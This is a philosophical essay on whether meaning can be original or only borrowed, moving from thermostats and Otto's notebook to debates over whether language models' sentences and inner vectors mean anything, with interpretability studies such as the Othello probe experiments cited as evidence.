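Dennett could fall back on the claim that a thermostat and a person differ in degree. That is probably true, and Bennett agrees that his own condition allows for degrees. But this is a difference in how complicated their behaviour is, not in how much of their meaning is borrowed. A novel has very rich content, all of it borrowed, while a frog's visual state has very simple content that seems not to be borrowed at all. That difference remains even if some cases are mixed, as the sleeper's robot may be in its first few years.

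A more radical response to the regress argument is to deny its first premise and say that nothing has any meaning. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* argues that we should take this view seriously, because we can be less certain than Descartes supposed that we have thoughts about things. The regress argument can't refute someone who rejects its first premise. But that person must explain, without mentioning meaning, why a shopper who reads "leeks" on a list brings home leeks. She must also explain what she is doing when she says that thoughts don't exist, if she isn't expressing one.

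### Content as a theorist's gloss

A more limited form of the denial concerns only the brain states that scientists study. Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content* that philosophers have generally looked for a robust relation that makes an inner state represent something, such as a causal link or an evolutionary function. Egan regards content as partly a gloss that theorists add. On such a view, saying that a toad's brain state represents prey is useful because it helps explain how a process in the toad's brain amounts to recognising something, but which content we should ascribe depends on what we are trying to explain.

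This would explain why scientists keep talking about representations although philosophers can't agree on what makes something a representation. Neander replies that explanatory aims have content too. A scientist who wants to explain how toads catch prey has an aim that is about toads, not geese. If content exists only relative to aims, then the content of her aim must exist relative to someone else's aim, which starts the regress that the argument for intrinsic meaning was meant to stop. If her aim has content of its own, then not all content is a gloss.

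One can avoid this result by applying the gloss view only to parts of brains and accepting that whole people really have thoughts. Neander allows that this is consistent, but says we still need an account of what gives people's thoughts their content. This restriction also makes it unclear whether anything about the toad could be mistaken when it snaps at a strip of cardboard, since the toad as a whole has no scientific aims and its brain states would have content only as a gloss.

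Someone might instead say that to be real is just to be useful in explanations, in the long run and all things considered. But by that standard, content that always remains useful is real, and the scientist who ascribes it to the toad has discovered something about the toad.

### Otto's notebook

Even philosophers who accept the distinction disagree about how it can be used. In 1998 Andy Clark, a British philosopher, and Chalmers imagined a man named Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another visitor would remember it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role in his life as memory does in the other visitor's.

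Adams and Aizawa disagree, holding that cognition involves representations with underived content. The ink in Otto's notebook has only derivative content, so they conclude that what happens on its pages isn't cognition. They also complain that their opponents mistake something that interacts with a mind for a part of it.

In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) replies that Adams and Aizawa assume, rather than argue, that cognition must involve underived content. He adds that they have no finished theory of how such content arises. He also finds their use of the distinction between derived and underived content odd, since Searle introduced it to attack the view that thinking is symbol processing.

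Clark and Menary both answer with the example of an imagined Venn diagram. By convention, the diagram's two overlapping circles stand for two groups, and the overlap stands for whatever belongs to both. Someone who solves a logical puzzle by picturing the circles is clearly thinking, yet her mental image seems to get its meaning from the same convention as a diagram on paper.

Menary adds the case of someone who silently says to himself that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful this morning, and then says the same sentence aloud. If words have only derivative content, and derivative content can't be part of thinking, then his silent remark wasn't a thought.

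Adams and Aizawa themselves supplied another example, from arithmetic. To multiply 347 by 957 in her head, a woman starts with 7 times 7, keeps the 9 and carries the 4. She learned both the numerals and the procedure from other people, and she could do the same thing with a pencil. Menary cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who thinks that evolution gave us only an approximate sense of quantity, and that we can calculate exactly because we learn words and symbols for numbers. Menary argues that if Adams and Aizawa are right, much of what Dehaene studies isn't cognition.

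Adams and Aizawa grant that a representation in the head and one on paper can have the same content, but they say that the two get it in different ways. Menary thinks that this makes the distinction pointless. That doesn't follow, because origins can matter even when nothing else differs. A forged signature can look exactly like the real one, but it doesn't bind anyone to a contract. Still, we know why a signature's origin matters to a contract, and Adams and Aizawa need to explain similarly why the origin of content matters to thinking.

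They could also say that the woman *learned* what overlapping circles mean from a convention but no longer borrows the meaning from it. If every logician adopted a different notation, she could still use her mental image to work out what two groups have in common. This is a reasonable answer, but a similar one applies to Otto. If everyone else forgot how to read, he could still use his notebook to find the museum.

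Adams and Aizawa would have to reply that the notebook still has a reader, Otto, while nobody reads the woman's image. But this counts against the notebook only if Otto is an *outside* reader, like the owner of an ordinary diary. If he and his notebook form a single system, as Clark and Chalmers believe, the ink depends on him for its meaning in the way that one of the woman's mental states may depend on her others. A stricter definition, on which content is original only if it depends on no other content, would exclude the notebook, but it would probably exclude the image of the circles too. Adams and Aizawa wanted the distinction to settle whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind, but we have to decide that before we can say whether the notebook gets its meaning from outside.

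## Whether the words and inner states of language models mean anything without a reader

Otto wrote the entries in his notebook and meant something by them. A language model such as ChatGPT may answer a question with a sentence that no person has ever written. If that sentence means anything, its meaning must come either from people, less directly than in Otto's case, or from the model.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Many layers then adjust each vector using information from the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "bank" comes to differ between the two sentences. The model uses the result to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. A program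 picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical settings to make the right token more probable. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the approach goes back to a hypothesis in linguistics that a word's distribution across texts can represent its meaning.

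Whether a language model's text means anything is a separate question from whether its internal vectors do. A photocopier produces meaningful pages, though nothing inside it is about what the pages describe. Conversely, a frog's visual state may be about flies, though frogs don't write.

### Whether a sentence needs someone who means it

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from two premises: that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

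Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means, even though her listeners find another interpretation more natural.

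This shows at most that some of a model's sentences are ambiguous. To reach the stronger conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any string of letters could have countless meanings under different conventions. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. A speaker must therefore pick out one set of conventions, and they think this requires intentions and beliefs about words. These intentions and beliefs can be implicit. If Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of the animal, that link between her thought and speech is her intention.

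They give several reasons for denying that models have anything similar. Tokens often don't match words. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors shows that they stand for language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about places and trains, whereas a model has stored only facts about which tokens follow which. They add that "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.

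That last claim is true only of the vector the model starts with. Later layers can separate the two meanings of "bat", as they do with "bank". If a later vector is about the animal and causes the model to produce "bat", the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. Their other reasons don't rule this out. Nothing in a neuron's electrical pulses marks them as being about trains either. So the second premise depends on whether a model's inner states have content.

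Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that the outputs *seem* meaningful because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them, and that this pretence gives the outputs "ersatz" meaning, which can still help us learn things. That they seem meaningful is only weak evidence that they are. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe how users of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA read understanding into its replies from superficial cues. But unlike an ant's track, which people could also read as a sentence, a model's output depends throughout on how people have used words.

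### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, base their argument on this difference. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one false sentence, which credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his one substantial belief about Peano fits only Gödel. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it traces back to Peano.

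A model trained on the same sentence picks up the word from the same people. Sceptics object that a model receives only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have histories of use, which can determine what they refer to even if the user knows nothing about them.

Luke belongs to a community of speakers, however, and a model may not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this objection with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but he isn't talking about the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who takes over a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but only a very undemanding one that small children have. They leave open whether models can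 have it. The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain between a word and its referent, but not that every link in the chain needs an intention.

They end with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where a screen of text is his only contact with the world. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy wants to get out, and someone who doubts that models have intentions will think this difference matters.

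In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain reference without appealing to intentions. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so if a famous boxer is its dominant source, the name refers to the boxer even when the model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. But here too the vector changes with its context, and the other Muhammad's name presumably reached the model through his own records, so a defender could apply the rule to each use of a name instead of to the name in general.

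Grindrod thinks the debate has relied too heavily on theories of mental content, since the question is about words. On Ruth Millikan's theory of language, words survive because people keep copying them, and people keep copying them because earlier uses were useful to speakers and hearers. A word gets its function from this lineage, whatever a particular speaker is thinking. Since a model's words belong to the same lineage, Grindrod concludes that they are meaningful even if the model has no mental states. He reaches a similar result with the British philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans separates the "producers" of a naming practice, who know the person or thing named and keep the name attached to it, from those who only pick the name up from them. Grindrod thinks a model can use names in the second way but can't be a producer.

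Grindrod wants to show that a model's words can have non-derivative meaning, by which he means meaning that need not come from a particular thinker's beliefs and intentions. This meaning is still derivative by the test of changing the readers, because the same output containing "bat" would be about spoons if English speakers had always used the word for spoons. The dispute about outputs is therefore whether they have derivative meaning or none.

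### New sentences and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop "bibliotechnism", the view that a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does. If a loose page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the copy is still about him, because it has the right causal link to what the author wrote.

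But models also produce new sentences. To explain how these could get their meaning from human writing, Lederman and Mahowald start with a machine that copies single words at random from human texts. Each word still refers to something, but if the machine happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", nothing makes the words a sentence. A slightly better machine takes a human sentence and swaps the names in it. If it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original.

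Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model's sentences inherit meaning if the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since a grammatical sentence can be nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Current models seem to be sensitive to intelligibility, because they nearly always produce intelligible text and would produce gibberish if they were trained on it.

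Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistics. They imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* could end up with the same settings as one trained on English. But English* speakers understand their language as well as we understand English, so the example changes what the training text means while keeping it intelligible to people. Lederman and Mahowald can say that the output would then have English* meanings, as a photocopy of an English* book would. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also observe that a photocopy preserves what its author meant, while a new sentence has no author. That is true, but it counts against the new sentence having meaning only if their first premise is correct.

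New *names* are a harder case for the comparison with a library. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to choose a historical person, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. They also describe a test in which a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things named are new as well.

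They consider four groups of people who might supply the reference:

- *People who rated the model's answers during training.* Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training can invent names too.
- *The model's creators.* If two teams built identical models, one as a chatbot and one for measuring the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the first used names meaningfully.
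- *The user.* A random process could generate the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *Readers.* This is the most promising suggestion, but readers would understand the same letters equally well if wind had blown them into the sand.

The name might also get its reference from the borrowed words around it. People often introduce a name by describing its bearer, and if "the Committee of Public Safety" already refers to something, "Marion Starlight" can refer to whoever best fits the description. This explanation is less satisfactory if the model gets so many facts wrong that someone else fits better, because we may still want to say that the model had Robespierre in mind.

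Lederman and Mahowald point out that one simple explanation of the case is that the model *intends* the name to refer to Robespierre. They attribute to Dennett and others the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if these explain its behaviour well. On that view, the case is evidence that models have intentions. They claim only that anyone who finds the view somewhat plausible should become more confident that models do. But if something in the model stands for Robespierre and controls what the model writes about Marion Starlight, researchers could look for it directly.

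### The vector grounding problem

Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to a system that defines them only by other symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask the same about a language model's vectors. They retell a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their signals, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. It has never come across a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to have no meaning of their own.

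Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things, such as linking a word with sensory images, other words, facts in a database or what a conversation partner has in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that all of these connect one representation with another, and that only *referential* grounding connects a representation with the thing it is about. If implants recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and a network learned to predict the recordings, its state for "football" would have rich links with images and kicking movements. But the network would have had no more direct contact with a football than a model trained on text.

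The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They think models can meet the first condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we learned about it from other people. The world affects what people write, so their text can connect a model to the world in the same way.

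For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question by standards such as truthfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some inner states then persist because they carry information that helps the model give true answers. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed at its function, so it can misrepresent.

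Fodor's disjunction problem arises again here. The people who rank answers reward whatever they believe is true, so a convincing falsehood scores as well as a truth. The model's states might therefore have the function of tracking what is true, or of tracking what is either true or convincing. The objection is weaker when a program checks the answer, for instance by running code the model has written, because nobody's opinion then affects the reward.

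On a theory like Shea's, whether the function belongs to the model or to the people who provide the feedback depends on whether the feedback physically shaped the model's states. If it did, the model could have functions of its own. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their position in a blog post, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak asked how a model differs from a PID controller, a device that engineers tune to keep a machine on target. By the same reasoning, a self-adjusting controller could have its own functions too. But if we gave a model's states functions according to what people use it for today, the standard would change whenever the users changed their minds, and the states' content would be derivative, like that of the drinks machine.

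Some critics doubt that the two conditions achieve much. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that referential grounding is the kind that matters but maintains that the problem is unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from grounding if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Grounding would still make a model's states about things, which is more basic than understanding language. A mouse's state can be about a predator although the mouse understands no language, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only something similar for models.

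### Changing what a state is supposed to represent

Part of the evidence comes from structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière report a study in which researchers gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, and it then did well at supplying the values for other colour words. In another study, researchers found simple mathematical mappings between the inner spaces of 12 models trained only on text and 14 networks trained only on images.

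As the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade showed, such correspondences are easy to find and don't amount to content unless the system uses them. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a possible exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in how they connect sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this exception, because an electrical gate can have the same pattern as "and" without joining anything true or false.

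Researchers can test whether a network uses a correspondence by changing the inner state and checking whether the output changes as it should if the state means what they suppose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with Othello, a board game in which every legal move places a disc that traps and turns over at least one of the opponent's. They trained a small network on about 20 million computer-generated games. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, and it learned to predict the next move. Only about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal.

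Li and colleagues then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the position on the board from the network's inner vectors. It got the contents of only 1.7% of squares wrong. They altered the vectors until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and let the network finish its calculation. They did this in 1,000 cases, including some boards that could never arise in a real game, and compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

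| Altered board | Average errors without the change to the vectors | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not arise in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The network had never seen the impossible positions, so it was not just recalling games. Its predictions depended on states that correspond to the board, and those states formed because they helped it predict moves. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative suggestion that prediction alone can sometimes ground a state, at least in areas with strict rules.

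In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's activity using about 30 million "features", patterns that tend to be active in particular kinds of text. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features connected with California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople".

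The researchers also examined a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the line ended in that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted features for chosen words into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word about 70% of the time. They said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

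These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model contains only links from one word to the next. They don't settle whether the "Texas" features are about the state of Texas or about the way people write about Texas. This is the distance problem again, with text in place of the light reaching a farmer's eyes. If training rewarded true answers about capitals, a theory based on functions gives a reason to say the features are about the state, which is harder to justify on a purely causal theory.

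### Who supplies the label

Researchers choose labels such as "Texas" and "black disc", but the Othello network gives us reason to doubt that they put the meaning in as well, because it shows that a label can be wrong. Li and colleagues labelled discs as black or white, and a simple linear probe using those labels read only about three quarters of squares correctly. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe could read more than 99% correctly if the labels were "mine", for discs of the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's. The network was already sorting discs this way when the first researchers labelled them black and white.

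Other labels do depend on the analyst. The rules and starting position of Othello stay the same if we turn the board through 180 degrees. We could therefore call every square by the name of the one opposite, so that D3 became E6, and explain the network's behaviour equally well. A computer generated the games, so there need not have been any physical boards for the states to be about. A pattern of relations does belong to the network, including which squares are next to each other and whose disc is on each. This pattern rules out most labellings but leaves a few. Text about real places has a causal history that can narrow the choice further.

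A program may represent something that no human language has a word for. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic reports to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a pattern we have no word for, shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. They warn that even a model that writes in English might use our words with meanings of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's inner states also have contents alien to us, because its training differs so much from a human life.

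This matters for tools that translate a model's inner activity into text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues trained language models to take inner vectors as input and answer questions about them in English. The trained models could report information that other researchers had fine-tuned into a model, even when it appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. On four tests, the best of them did at least as well as earlier methods that use a model's inner activity. But such a translator always answers in human terms, even if the vector has no human equivalent, and it may guess from the subject of the text. We can check its answer by changing the vector, as in the Othello study.

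Anything that translates a model's inner states into words is also a reader of them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey instead had the model report on its own states. He added the vector for a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. So a state can sometimes inform the model's own reports as well as an analyst's. But a state can have content without being reportable, as a mouse's states do.

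### Whether sampling rules out a meaning of its own

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that models' apparent aboutness is only derivative. His main concern is moral responsibility, which he thinks requires an agent that can commit itself to actions and regard them as its own. He thinks such commitment requires intrinsic aboutness. He compares a model to a thermometer, whose wrong readings are malfunctions rather than mistakes. In his view, someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard does make a mistake, because the thought means something to her.

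Keshet argues from how language models work. Training rewards a model for matching statistical patterns in text, and truth isn't part of the objective. The model then draws each token at random from a probability distribution, which Keshet says isn't deliberation. On this view, models that write out reasoning steps first are only drawing more tokens.

Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. But a state can have content that nobody chose, as a frog's visual state may. We also can't tell what a model's states are about from its training objective. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it may have produced states that are about flies or hawks. Similarly, the Othello network was trained only to predict the next move, but it formed states that track the whole board. When models are also fine-tuned for accuracy, Keshet's description of training is even less complete.

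Keshet's remaining requirement is that a state must mean something *for the system itself*. If this means that the system must feel something, his conclusion depends on the claims that consciousness is the source of meaning and that models aren't conscious, and the facts about sampling establish neither. If it means only that the system must use the state, the experiments suggest that some states in models qualify. Keshet could still be right about responsibility, since a system might represent a board correctly without being answerable for anything.

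### Cameras, robots and software

Many models now take images as well as text. Keshet thinks this makes little difference, because such models often neglect the image and produce descriptions that don't fit it. This is a good reason to doubt that they use images reliably, but a state can have content even if it is often wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think a camera isn't enough, but for a different reason. Without the right training history, a network's states may represent only patterns of pixels. Sending commands to a robot that a separate program controls doesn't help a language model either. They see more promise in "vision-language-action" models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. These train on images, language, the positions of the robot's own joints and records of its movements, so the same training shapes both what the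 model detects and what it does.

Suppose such a robot is picking up a cup, and one of its states represents the cup as 5 centimetres too far to the left, so the gripper misses. This resembles the error of Shea's robot, which stopped short of its power source. However, the function of the state depends on how the robot learned. If the robot only imitated recordings of people moving its arms, its states may have the function of matching those movements. If it learned to grasp cups by trial and error, they more plausibly have the function of tracking where the cup is.

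The theories in earlier sections give different results for a chatbot that trained on text and a robot that learned in this second way.

| Source of meaning | Chatbot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links | Possible, through what people wrote | Possible, through its own camera |
| Functions that come from learning | If training selected states for tracking facts | If training selected states for tracking cups |
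| Helping the system to maintain itself | No | Only if its actions keep it going |
| Felt meaning, on integrated information theory | Not on an ordinary computer | Not on an ordinary computer |
| Searle's view | Not from running the program | Not from adding a camera and arms |

The first row still needs an answer to the disjunction problem, and using a robot doesn't make the problem easier to solve. If the gripper closes on a mug-shaped candle, the robot's state may have been about cups or about anything the gripper could grasp in the same way.

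Language models also act through agents, which typically combine a model with a search tool, a way to run code, and files where it stores notes. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content, and suggest that different parts may get it from different histories. The notes raise the same question as Otto's notebook. Their meaning is derivative if the language model is the whole system, but less clearly so if the model and its files form a single system.
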